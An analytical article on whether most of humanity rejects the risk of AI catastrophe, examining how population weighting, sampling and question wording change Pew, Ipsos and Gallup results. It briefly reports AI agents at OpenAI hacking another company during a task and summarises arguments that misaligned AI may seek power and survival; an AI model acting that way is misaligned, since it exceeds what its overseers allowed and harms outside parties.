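# Population-weighted world opinion on AI and the claim that most of humanity rejects the risk of catastrophe

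## The argument that AI companies impose an unwanted risk, and the reply from world opinion

Pollsters estimate world opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) by asking people in many countries the same questions and combining the answers. One method, population weighting, counts each country's result in proportion to its population, so India counts more than two hundred times as much as Ireland. The choice of method can change the result, which people now cite in a moral dispute over whether a handful of companies may impose a risk on all of humanity.

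The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Some of their own researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Extinction is the extreme case. Critics object that nobody gave the companies permission to expose the world to this risk. The reply is that, in surveys, people in China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have about two fifths of the world's population, express hope about AI.

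### The argument

Laid out as premises, the critics' case is short:

1. Advanced AI carries a real chance of catastrophe.
2. That chance falls on everyone, including people who never use AI.
3. Most people do not want it.
4. Imposing an unwanted risk of this size is wrong.

If all four hold, the frontier developers are wronging most of the people alive by exposing them to a chance of harm they did not choose, which philosophers call risk imposition.

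In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes this argument with a story about a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. In the AI case, nobody knows the odds, and both the possible benefit (a very useful product) and the possible loss (eight billion lives) are far larger. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman has sought permission from few or none of the people whose lives may be at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

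Others make the same complaint less formally. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said at a summit in New Delhi that governments were letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* is angrier and more explicit about consent. It argues that the companies are building the technology "without the permission or consent of the people" and that a public vote would probably end the effort.

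The least disputed premise is that the risk falls on everyone. It has force because oversight does not extend as far as the danger, and a farmer in Bihar, for example, has no say in which security bodies get to test a company's models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had not shared its latest model with any security body outside the United States, though OpenAI had let Britain's AI Security Institute test its own newest one.

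### What people at the companies say about the odds

Häggström's argument that catastrophe is possible has two parts. First, evolution is unlikely to have brought human brains close to the limit of intelligence, so engineers could build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power. He thinks this could happen soon but grants that reasonable people dispute the timing. Second, unless someone solves alignment, the problem of giving such machines goals that match human values, they may pursue other goals, and survival and resources help with nearly any goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a small early example from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company while solving a problem. People could also cause the damage themselves by using AI to help design biological weapons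 or cripple infrastructure.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

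Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, has given estimates as high as 20%. These estimates measure different things. Hubinger means the death of everyone by a certain date, while Amodei's phrase could cover much less, so Truthdig overstates his claim when it reports a 25% chance that AI kills everyone.

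These estimates are personal judgements, not calculations, and Axios points out that inside a laboratory "10%" may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. They also concern machines that do not exist yet. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low; he worries about AI that improves itself into superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the talk was public relations ahead of the two companies' stock-market listings. Her suspicion is hard to reconcile with the case of Coxon, who said that he heard the same fears in private and gave up his job over them.

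The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that systems built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still condemns companies for continuing to build something they believe is so lethal. He has a point about the companies' character. A driver who jumps the bridge believing he has a one-in-ten chance of killing his passengers is reckless even if the jump is quite safe. But in that case the passengers were never in much danger. The argument's first premise is about real danger, so it would fail if the companies had overestimated the risk in the same way.

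Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that its size depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also regards a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first. A critic can accept most of this and still reply that if the risk depends on choices, it matters all the more who makes them, and that a company's confidence in its own care does not settle whether it may impose the risk on others. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", although a say in how people use a technology is less than a say in whether companies build it.

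### How much risk is too much

The fourth premise refers to a risk "of this size", and the size matters. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being fatal, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street. One in a million is a harder case, because across eight billion people the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, a great many for a single product. He does not, however, base a prohibition on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

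Häggström takes a name for the missing number, the "Faust parameter", from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It is the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. Aaronson gives his own as 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from some of them. Häggström does not state his, but he places it well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every new model carried a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

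The Faust parameter shows what critics would have to know to claim that most people refuse the risk. They would have to know that, for more than half of the world's adults, the actual danger exceeds the level they would accept.

### The reply from world opinion

Truthdig's article lists the populations of China and India among those a hostile superintelligence might annihilate, but its evidence of what the public wants comes from the United States. In one survey, 43% of US employees viewed AI favourably, and in a Pew Research Center poll, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. This leaves the critics' argument open to challenge, because opinion elsewhere is different.

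Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for a poll published in September 2026. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them, according to Damien Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. More than 90% of respondents in China and Vietnam and more than two thirds in Nigeria expected AI mostly to make daily life better, compared with 36% in the United States. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First, in which Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by respondents in Vietnam and India. SAN's *Most wealthy nations are scared of AI, but one is really excited* cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

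Several people have drawn on this contrast in public, though nobody seems to have turned it into a full answer to the critics. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, described the Global South as "a little bit more optimistic" than the West, according to Capelouto (2026), *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*. Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, said that "the prevailing emotions are overwhelmingly positive" in GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*, a conversation presented in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI and also worked with Gallup on the poll. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) comes closest to a full answer, summing up the mood outside the West as "AI might kill us all but we want it now". However, its evidence is a declaration by the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies,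 not a measure of public opinion. The declaration also mentions safety and the mitigation of risks, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, supported outside checks on AI companies in his speech at the same summit.

The reply given here is therefore a reconstruction. A critic who says that humanity does not want this risk is making a claim about billions of people, most of whom live in Asia and Africa. In the most populous countries, hope about AI outweighs fear, so the critic speaks for a minority of the world's population, and mostly a rich one. A critic who appeals to the wishes of the majority has to accept those wishes even when they are unwelcome.

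The reply is stronger because people with poor schools and distant clinics have more to gain from AI than a professor in Gothenburg or Berkeley does, and they know it. Häggström's passenger stands to gain only five minutes, but a passenger who is bleeding to death on the way to hospital might tell the driver to jump. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* reports that in a survey of 1,864 adults aged 18 to 35, most of them in lower-income African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning. Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

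### Samples and panels

All these percentages come from a few thousand people, so their reliability depends on how the pollsters recruited those people. Pollsters question a small group, called a sample, to learn about a larger population, such as all the adults of Nigeria.

In a probability sample almost every adult has a known chance of being chosen. Researchers might draw districts at random, then households within each district, then one adult in each household. Because chance does the choosing, they can work out how far the answer is likely to stray from the truth. With 1,000 people picked purely at random the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, in 95 samples out of 100, and it is nearly the same for India as for Ireland, since it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. (Gallup's margins ran from 2.2 to 4.9 points.)

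An online panel instead draws on a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The company running it selects members until their age, sex and region match the census. This is cheap and quick, but the company cannot so easily correct for whatever made these people join, beginning with the fact that they use the internet. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults use the internet and 80% of those are hopeful about AI, compared with half of everyone else. The true figure for all adults is 62%, but the panel will show 80%, and interviewing ten times as many members will not reduce the error.

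The direction of the error is fairly predictable for AI. In almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users of AI were the least anxious about it, so a sample with many users will lean towards hope. Two thirds of the young adults in the survey allAfrica describes said they used AI every day, whereas in the median Gallup country 57% of people had never tried it. The two surveys cover different countries and ages, but youth alone probably cannot explain a gap that wide.

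### Two readings of "most people do not want it"

The third premise has two readings, so even a perfect sample would leave a question about it. The weak reading is that most people have not agreed to the risk. The strong reading is that a risk-averse majority, more than half of the world's adults, would refuse the risk of catastrophe even in return for the benefits on offer. The two are easy to confuse, and the surveys bear on them differently.

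Hopeful poll answers do little to rebut the weak form of the argument. Somebody who tells Gallup that AI will improve daily life has not given OpenAI permission for anything. Most critics need only the weak form, because their objections do not depend on what people would have answered if asked. Häggström objects that Altman did not ask, and Coxon objects that a gamble of this kind "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

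The weak form, however, also applies to risks that people tolerate. Hardly anyone has agreed to coal smoke or aircraft overhead, and Häggström himself accepts that a veto for every person would stop most large projects, which is a difficulty for the theory of consent. Anyone who relies on the weak form must therefore explain why missing agreement is damning here when people tolerate it elsewhere. Only the size of the danger can explain this, so the argument again depends on the disputed 10%.

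The strong form is a claim about what people would choose, and surveys could confirm or refute it. Truthdig relies on it to predict how a vote would go. The hopeful majorities are evidence here, since people who expect more from AI will presumably accept more risk to get it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the survey question. Gallup asked about daily life and about feelings, and on average 72% of respondents reported curiosity, happiness or excitement while 41% reported worry, sadness or anger. Those figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents reported both kinds of feeling. Curiosity, the most common answer, is also compatible with alarm, and none of these results can be used to calculate a Faust parameter.

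The burden of proof is also uneven, because those who make the reply can defeat the strong form by showing that half of the world's adults or fewer would refuse the risk. They do not need to show that a majority would accept it. If 45% would refuse, 30% would accept and 25% had no view, the strong form would be false and the weak form true. Defeating the strong form therefore does not show that humanity has accepted the risk.

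## How counting people instead of countries changes the result

An international survey reports results by country, so determining whether more than half of the world's adults would refuse the risk requires combining those results into one figure. The usual ways of combining them can give different answers.

### Three summaries of one survey

Suppose a survey covers *n* countries. Write *p*<sub>i</sub> for the share of people in country *i* who gave a certain answer, and *a*<sub>i</sub> for the number of adults who live there. The equal-country average is the plain mean of the national shares:

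*m* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

The population-weighted share multiplies each national share by the country's adults, adds up the results and divides by all the adults in the survey's countries:

*P* = (*p*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>) / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>)

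The numerator estimates how many adults would give the answer. A country's weight, *w*<sub>i</sub>, is its number of adults divided by the denominator. The median across countries also doesn't account for population, because it is the middle value when the national results are ordered from lowest to highest.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 19% of Indians and 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Counting the two countries equally gives an average of 34.5%. Weighting them by adult population, about 1,030 million in India and 270 million in the United States, gives (19 × 1,030 + 50 × 270) / 1,300, or about 25%.

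The totals in this section are rounded and use the United Nations' 2025 estimates of people aged 18 and over. They exclude children because pollsters do not interview them. Excluding them matters most for countries with young populations. Nigeria has almost three times as many people as Germany but only about 1.7 times as many adults, since nearly half of Nigerians are under 18.

A weighted share lies between the lowest and highest national results, so an answer chosen by less than half of respondents in every country can't reach a majority under any weighting. The share also covers only the countries surveyed, and people elsewhere may think differently.

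### Concern and excitement in Pew's survey

Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) summarises the answers with medians, and its table of national results also allows the other two summaries.

| Answer | Median across countries | Equal-country average | Weighted by adults |
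|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| None of these | 4% | 6% | 14% |

Weighting by total population instead of adult population would put concern at about 29%, because India has a younger population than most of the other countries and would count for a little more.

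So counting people lowers concern by about five points and leaves excitement where it was. The reason lies in the largest countries.

| Country | Adults (millions) | Weight | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,030 | 39.6% | 19% | 16% |
| United States | 270 | 10.4% | 50% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 200 | 7.7% | 32% | 14% |
| Brazil | 160 | 6.2% | 48% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 120 | 4.6% | 24% | 20% |
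| Japan | 105 | 4.0% | 28% | 16% |
| Mexico | 95 | 3.7% | 35% | 13% |
| The other 18 | 619 | 23.8% | 34% | 16% |

The gap between the weighted share and the plain mean follows a simple rule:

*P* − *m* = the sum, over all countries, of (*w*<sub>i</sub> − 1/*n*) × (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *m*)

The first bracket is how much more a country counts when people are the unit, and the second is how far its answer is from the average. A country changes the total only if both are large. India's weight rises from 4% (one country in 25) to almost 40%, and its concern is nearly 16 points below the mean, which lowers the total by about 5.6 points. The United States adds back one point. The remaining countries roughly cancel out, and the total falls by 4.8 points. India has the same weight on excitement, but its 16% matches the average, so it doesn't change the total.

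Without India, weighting by population raises the share of concerned people instead of lowering it. The weighted share across the other 24 countries is 37%, above the unweighted mean, because the United States and Brazil have large populations and many worried people. The lower weighted figure for all 25 countries mostly reflects Pew's Indian sample, so it is weak evidence about "the world".

Those five points went to people who chose none of the three answers, not to excitement or mixed feelings. About 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians chose none, compared with 2% of Americans. Among those who did choose, weighting lowers concern only from about 37% to 35%. How to interpret the missing answers depends on how much respondents know.

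According to the reply to the critics, hope outweighs fear in the most populous countries. Pew polled three of the four countries, and its figures do not support this. More people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in India (19% against 16%), Nigeria (24% against 20%) and Indonesia (32% against 14%). The gaps in India and Nigeria are small, and the largest group in all three countries felt both concerned and excited. Opinion there could fairly be described as mixed, with some lean towards worry.

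Pew's survey did not include China, whose 1,140 million adults would have a weight of about 30% if they joined the other 25 countries. Even if every adult in China were more excited than concerned, the excited share of the total would be 41%, so adding China could not produce an enthusiastic majority. For the mainly excited to outnumber the mainly concerned overall, they would have to lead by more than 34 points within China. The largest such lead in any of Pew's 25 countries was eight points, in Israel. China may well be an exception, since in Gallup's poll more than nine in ten Chinese respondents expected AI mostly to improve daily life.

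### The 2026 results

Pew repeated the question in 2026 in 37 countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines but again not China. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports medians of 37% for "more concerned" and 41% for "equally concerned and excited". Israel was the only country where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned, so concern still matched or exceeded excitement in India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Because the 2026 survey covered more countries, the three-point rise since 2025 in the median for "more concerned" does not by itself show that opinion has shifted.

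Concern rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands, six in Hungary and four in Australia. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. If nothing changed in the other 19 countries of the 2025 survey, the equal-country average of concern would rise by 1.4 points but the population-weighted share by only 0.4. About half of that 0.4 would come from the small American increase, and Sweden's nine-point rise would add 0.03. Rising concern across northern Europe can therefore change a headline about "countries" while barely changing the share of people who are concerned.

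India could have the opposite effect and raise the weighted total. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* notes that Indians in the 2026 survey were less apprehensive than people in middle-income countries as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports median concern of 31% in those countries. If India had risen from 19% to 31%, it would have added almost five points to the weighted total, bringing it to about 35%. The true 2026 figure for the original 25 countries is therefore probably no higher than that.

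The same analysis gives reason not to exaggerate the divide between rich and poor countries. People in middle-income countries were less often concerned than people in high-income countries, with medians of 31% and 40%, but they were no more often mainly excited, with medians of 13% and 14%.

### Benefits and nervousness in Ipsos's survey

The case that the world is hopeful about AI relies more on the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the market research company Ipsos. It asks people in 32 countries whether they agree with statements about products and services that use AI, including that these have more benefits than drawbacks and that they "make me nervous" (Ipsos, 2026).

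In Ipsos's average, which counts each country equally, 55% agree with the statement about benefits. That figure rises to about 71% in a rough calculation that weights countries by total population, while nervousness stays near 50% with either method.

The 16-point jump is much larger than the year-to-year changes that usually attract attention. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its regular overview of the AI field, reports that the share of respondents "globally" who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous reached 52%. The survey covers some thirty countries, many of them rich and fairly small, though readers can easily take "globally" to mean all of humanity. Counting each person equally gives a very different number.

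How solid is the 71%? In a list like Ipsos's, China has about 30% of the adults and India about 27%, where each would have 3% if countries counted equally. Moving from total population to adults makes little difference, because the two countries together keep a weight of about 57%: China gains roughly two points and India loses them, and the benefits figure moves by less than a point. A more important matter is how high the two countries score. Suppose that the other 30 countries, weighted by population, stood at 55%. For the total to reach 71%, China and India would have to average

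(0.71 − 0.43 × 0.55) / 0.57 = 0.83

or 83%. That is the score of China alone in the earlier Ipsos poll that SAN cited, so Indians would have to see benefits about as often as the Chinese do. If the two countries averaged 75%, the total would be 66%. It is safer, then, to speak of about two thirds to seven in ten than to lean on the exact figure. Every value in that range is well above one half, and on this question the reply from world opinion does get its majority.

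Weighting by population barely changes average nervousness because opposing effects roughly cancel out. Indians are among the most excited people in Ipsos's survey and also among the most nervous, and the same person can be both because Ipsos asks about each statement separately. India and China shift the result on benefits in the same direction. On nervousness, India raises the average, while populous countries where people are calmer lower it. China is the only one of these large enough to match India. The rest of the offset comes from small, very nervous countries, which lose almost all their influence when people are counted instead of countries.

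A population-weighted total near 50% can mean that about half the people in every country are nervous about AI, or that widespread nervousness in India happens to offset calm in China. The two cases are equivalent for a critic who wants to know how many people are worried, but the second is less stable. A change of mood in either India or China would move the total by several points, while changes in Belgium and Chile would barely affect it.

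The same populations can yield a majority of about 70% who agree with Ipsos's statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and a minority of 15% who tell Pew they are more excited than concerned, largely because the questions differ. Someone who sees more benefits than drawbacks can also feel equally concerned and excited, which is the middle answer that about 42% of people gave Pew. The wording of a benefits question also matters. Only 49% of Ipsos's respondents agreed that AI's possible benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs. Weighting can correct for the size of countries, but it cannot show what people think about AI's dangers when the question was about its usefulness.

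### How few countries decide the total

A statistic called the effective number of countries measures how concentrated the weights are. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

*N* = 1 / (*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>²)

If 32 countries count equally, the squares of their weights add up to 1/32 and *N* is 32, while if one country has all the weight, *N* is 1. In Ipsos's survey, China and India have weights of 0.30 and 0.27. Their squares alone add up to about 0.16, so *N* can be at most about six. Including the other thirty countries brings it to between five and six. For Pew's 25 countries in 2025, *N* is 5.4, even though they don't include China.

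If every country's sample has a margin of error of three points, the equal-country average of 25 countries has a margin of 3/√25, or 0.6 points. The population-weighted share has a margin of 3/√5.4, or 1.3 points, as if Pew had polled only five or six countries. That margin is still small. Errors that do not come from chance are a greater worry, and each country's error affects the total in proportion to its weight. If the Indian figure in Pew's survey is ten points off because of who answers or how they understand the question, the weighted total is off by four points. The same error in Hungary would change the total by 0.03 points.

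Weighting by population rightly gives India a large share of the total, because so many people live there. Whether a decision about everyone should count people or countries is a separate moral question. But the surveys give China and India more weight than their populations justify. The two countries have about 37% of the world's adults but 57% of the adults in Ipsos's countries, because the survey leaves out places such as Ethiopia, Egypt and Vietnam. In a true world total, the effective number of countries would be about 13.

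This matters for the 71% too. If Ipsos's countries have about 3.7 billion adults, another 2.1 billion live elsewhere, and their views would have to be counted to know what share of the world sees more benefits than drawbacks. If 71% of people in the survey's countries agree but only 40% of those elsewhere do, the world share is about 60%. For the world share to fall below half, agreement elsewhere would have to be under roughly 13%, which is hard to believe. If the national samples are sound, it is therefore fairly safe to say that a majority of the world's adults agree, but the size of that majority is uncertain.

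### An earlier attempt to poll the whole world

One survey came close to covering everyone. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports Gallup interviews with 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Gallup asked them whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said mostly help, 28% said mostly harm, 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know. Gallup normally weights its world figures by adult population, so the 39% is probably weighted that way too.

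The hopeful were the largest group, but they fell well short of a majority. Three in ten people took no side, and a defender of the reply would need an argument to count them as hopeful. Among those who took a side, 58% said AI would mostly help. Men were more optimistic than women, 42% to 35%.

The regions differed far more than the total suggests. In Eastern Asia, which includes China and Japan, 57% said mostly help and 13% mostly harm. In Eastern Africa, 51% said mostly harm. More people also said mostly harm than mostly help in Central and Western Africa, Northern Africa, Southern Africa and Southern Asia. These are mostly poor regions, where, according to the reply from world opinion, people have the most to gain and should therefore be the most hopeful.

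Two of the four countries, China and Indonesia, are in Eastern and Southeastern Asia, which leaned towards help. The other two are in regions that leaned towards harm, India in Southern Asia and Nigeria in Central and Western Africa. Regional results do not establish what people in each country thought, though India has most of Southern Asia's people and Nigeria has about half of Western Africa's. The poll gives little support to the idea that the world's most populous countries shared a hopeful view of AI in 2021.

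The Risk Poll was conducted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when most people had probably never knowingly talked to an AI system. In Gallup's 2026 poll, more than two thirds of Nigerians expected AI mostly to improve daily life. Opinions may have changed a great deal as people found that AI could help them with letters or homework. The questions in the two polls also differ, and someone can expect AI to improve their own daily life but still fear its effect on their country over two decades. The Risk Poll is poor evidence of what people think now, but it is better evidence that poverty does not always go with optimism about AI, since a majority or near-majority in poor countries once leaned towards pessimism.

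Another question in the same poll bears more directly on risk. When asked whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, 65% of people worldwide said no and 27% said yes. No more than 45% said yes in any country, so no weighting of countries could produce a majority who would feel safe. People can evidently think that AI will mostly help and still not want to trust their lives to it. Most people had never seen a driverless car in 2021, so the answers may reflect unfamiliarity more than judgement, but people are also unfamiliar with superintelligence.

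### Whether the four countries dominate

China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria together hold about 41% of the world's people, so they have a large effect on any population-weighted total but cannot produce a majority without other countries.

Suppose, for the sake of the sum, that 35% of people everywhere else would accept the risk of catastrophe in return for the benefits on offer. No survey has measured this; 35% simply represents a world outside the four countries that is sceptical but not unanimous. For half of humanity to accept, the share within the four countries would have to be

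(0.50 − 0.59 × 0.35) / 0.41 = 0.72

or about 72%.

With adults only, the four countries' share rises to about 43%. Nigeria falls from 2.9% of the world's people to 2.1% of its adults, but China, where the population is much older, goes from 17% to nearly 20% and more than makes up for it. The threshold comes down slightly:

(0.50 − 0.57 × 0.35) / 0.43 = 0.70

It depends heavily on the assumption about everyone else.

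| Share accepting outside the four countries | Share that must accept inside them |
|---|---|
| 12% | 100% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 35% | 70% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the 2025 Pew survey, 32% of Indonesians and 19% of Indians said they were mainly concerned about AI, and no more than 20% in either country were mainly excited. These figures are weak evidence that 70% of people in these countries accept a chance of dying in exchange for AI. Ipsos's figures are closer to that threshold, with about 70% agreeing that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but that question doesn't ask about catastrophe.

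The critics' strong claim, that more than half of the world's adults would refuse, also depends on high refusal rates outside the four countries. If 35% of adults in the four countries would refuse, at least 61% of adults elsewhere must refuse as well. If only 20% in the four countries would refuse, the required share elsewhere is 73%. In no country that Pew polled in 2025 were more than half of adults even mainly concerned about AI, although concern about AI in daily life is different from refusing a risk of death.

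If enough people are undecided, neither side may reach its threshold. For example, if 45% of adults in the four countries accept the risk, 25% refuse it and 30% are undecided, while elsewhere 35% accept it, 55% refuse it and 10% are undecided, then about 39% of the world's adults accept the risk and 42% refuse it.

Both sides tend to overlook a third group of countries. High-income countries have about a fifth of the world's adults. Outside those and the four countries live some 37%, more than two billion adults in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and many other places. If 65% of people in high-income countries and 35% of people in the four would refuse, the critics have a majority only if more than about 59% of the third group would refuse too. This group is larger than the high-income one, but pollsters have studied it least. Pew's 2026 survey covered several of its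 countries. The World Risk Poll covered far more and found the most pessimism there, though most people had heard little of AI at the time.

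## Who is interviewed in China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria

Any population-weighted figure on AI depends heavily on whom pollsters reach in the most populous countries. Three surveys allow a comparison. Ipsos (2026) ran its latest AI Monitor online in March and April 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Ipsos also polled about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google, which sells AI products. In the spring of 2025, Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia and Nigeria as part of the 25-country survey that Poushter and colleagues describe.

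| Survey | China | India | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | 1,000 online, aged 16–74 | 1,000 online, aged 18+ | 500 online, aged 21–74 | none |
| Ipsos for Google, 2025 | none | 1,000 online | none | 1,000 online |
| Pew, 2025 | none | face to face | face to face | face to face |

Pew left China out again in 2026. Ipsos warns that its samples in China, India and Indonesia are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and that it does not adjust its international average for population size. Weighting the Ipsos results by population gives a figure of about 71% who see more benefits than drawbacks, but in that figure some 2,500 mostly urban internet users represent about three billion people.

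### India

Ipsos (2026) conducted 1,000 online interviews in India "among NCCS A". This is the top class in the New Consumer Classification System, which sorts households by the chief earner's education and the number of durable goods they own, such as ceiling fans, according to Kantar's *Why understanding India’s growing middle class is harder than ever before*. In 2016, afaqs reported that class A made up 21% of Indian households with a television. That share has probably changed since, but even then it overstated class A's share of all Indian households, because it left out homes without a television, which are mostly poorer. Suresh Ramalingam, who runs Ipsos in India, said the 2026 results reflect a "higher socio economic class" and a more urban view.

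Such a sample misses villagers, poorer city-dwellers and everyone offline. DataReportal, which compiles internet statistics, estimated in its *Digital 2025* country reports that 55% of Indians were online early that year, which left about 650 million people offline, including children. Newer estimates of the share online are much higher, some near 70%, but even those leave more than 400 million people offline.

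Ipsos used to reach a broader group. In 2025, according to Agency Reporter, the Indian sample had about 2,200 people, and interviewers met some 1,800 of them in person. The results before and after the change look like this:

| Indians who agree that AI products… | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 65% | 62% | 67% | 80% |
| make them excited | 66% | 63% | 65% | 79% |
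| make them nervous | 58% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

The first two rows barely moved for three years, then both jumped by 13 or 14 points in the year Ipsos switched to interviewing affluent people online. Ipsos's average across all countries hardly changed, from 56% in the 2025 edition (Ipsos 2025) to 55%, though Stanford HAI puts the 2025 figure at 59%, which would make the fall four points. The new sample is the obvious explanation for the jumps, but it isn't proven. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, so large swings can have other causes, and some Indians may really have warmed to AI.

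### Why 80% and 16% can both describe India

Ipsos found that 80% of its respondents in India saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Pew found that 16% of its respondents there were mainly excited about it. The 64-point gap comes partly from differences in who was interviewed and partly from differences in the questions. Results from countries with better samples show how much the questions contribute.

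Agency Reporter reproduces a list of 17 countries, nearly all of them rich, where Ipsos regards its sample as representative of adults under 75. Pew polled 15 of those countries in spring 2025, the same season as Ipsos. On average across the 15, 48% of Ipsos respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, while 15% of Pew respondents were more excited than concerned. This gap of 33 points appeared even though the samples were broadly representative, and it ranged from 21 points in Sweden to 45 in South Korea.

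| Country, 2025 | Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | Poushter and colleagues: more excited than concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 countries with representative samples (mean) | 48% | 15% | 33 |
| South Africa | 64% | 18% | 46 |
| Turkey | 66% | 19% | 47 |
| Brazil | 58% | 10% | 48 |
| India | 67% | 16% | 51 |
| Mexico | 70% | 13% | 57 |
| Indonesia | 85% | 14% | 71 |

The other six countries that both organisations polled are middle-income ones where Ipsos's respondents were more urban or better off than the general public. The gap was wider in each of these six than in any of the 15. A sampling problem could explain this, but people in middle-income countries may also have more to hope for from useful products, or may be more likely to agree with statements in a survey.

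About 33 of India's 64 points match the gap that the difference between the questions produces elsewhere. About 13 more appeared in 2026, when the sample also changed. Of the remaining 18 or so, perhaps six come from the 26% of Indians who gave Pew none of its three answers; among those who did answer, 22% were mainly excited. The last 12 or so could come from sampling, since even the broader 2025 sample leaned towards cities, or from a real Indian enthusiasm for products alongside mixed feelings about AI in general.

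The poll for Google offers a second estimate because its question resembles Pew's. Respondents chose between excited, mostly excited, mostly concerned and concerned, with no middle option, and 69% of those in India picked one of the two excited answers. In Pew's survey, 39% of Indians said they were equally concerned and excited. If they had split evenly when pressed, the excited share among Indians who answered would have been (16 + 19.5) / 74, or 48%, which is 21 points lower than in the Google poll.

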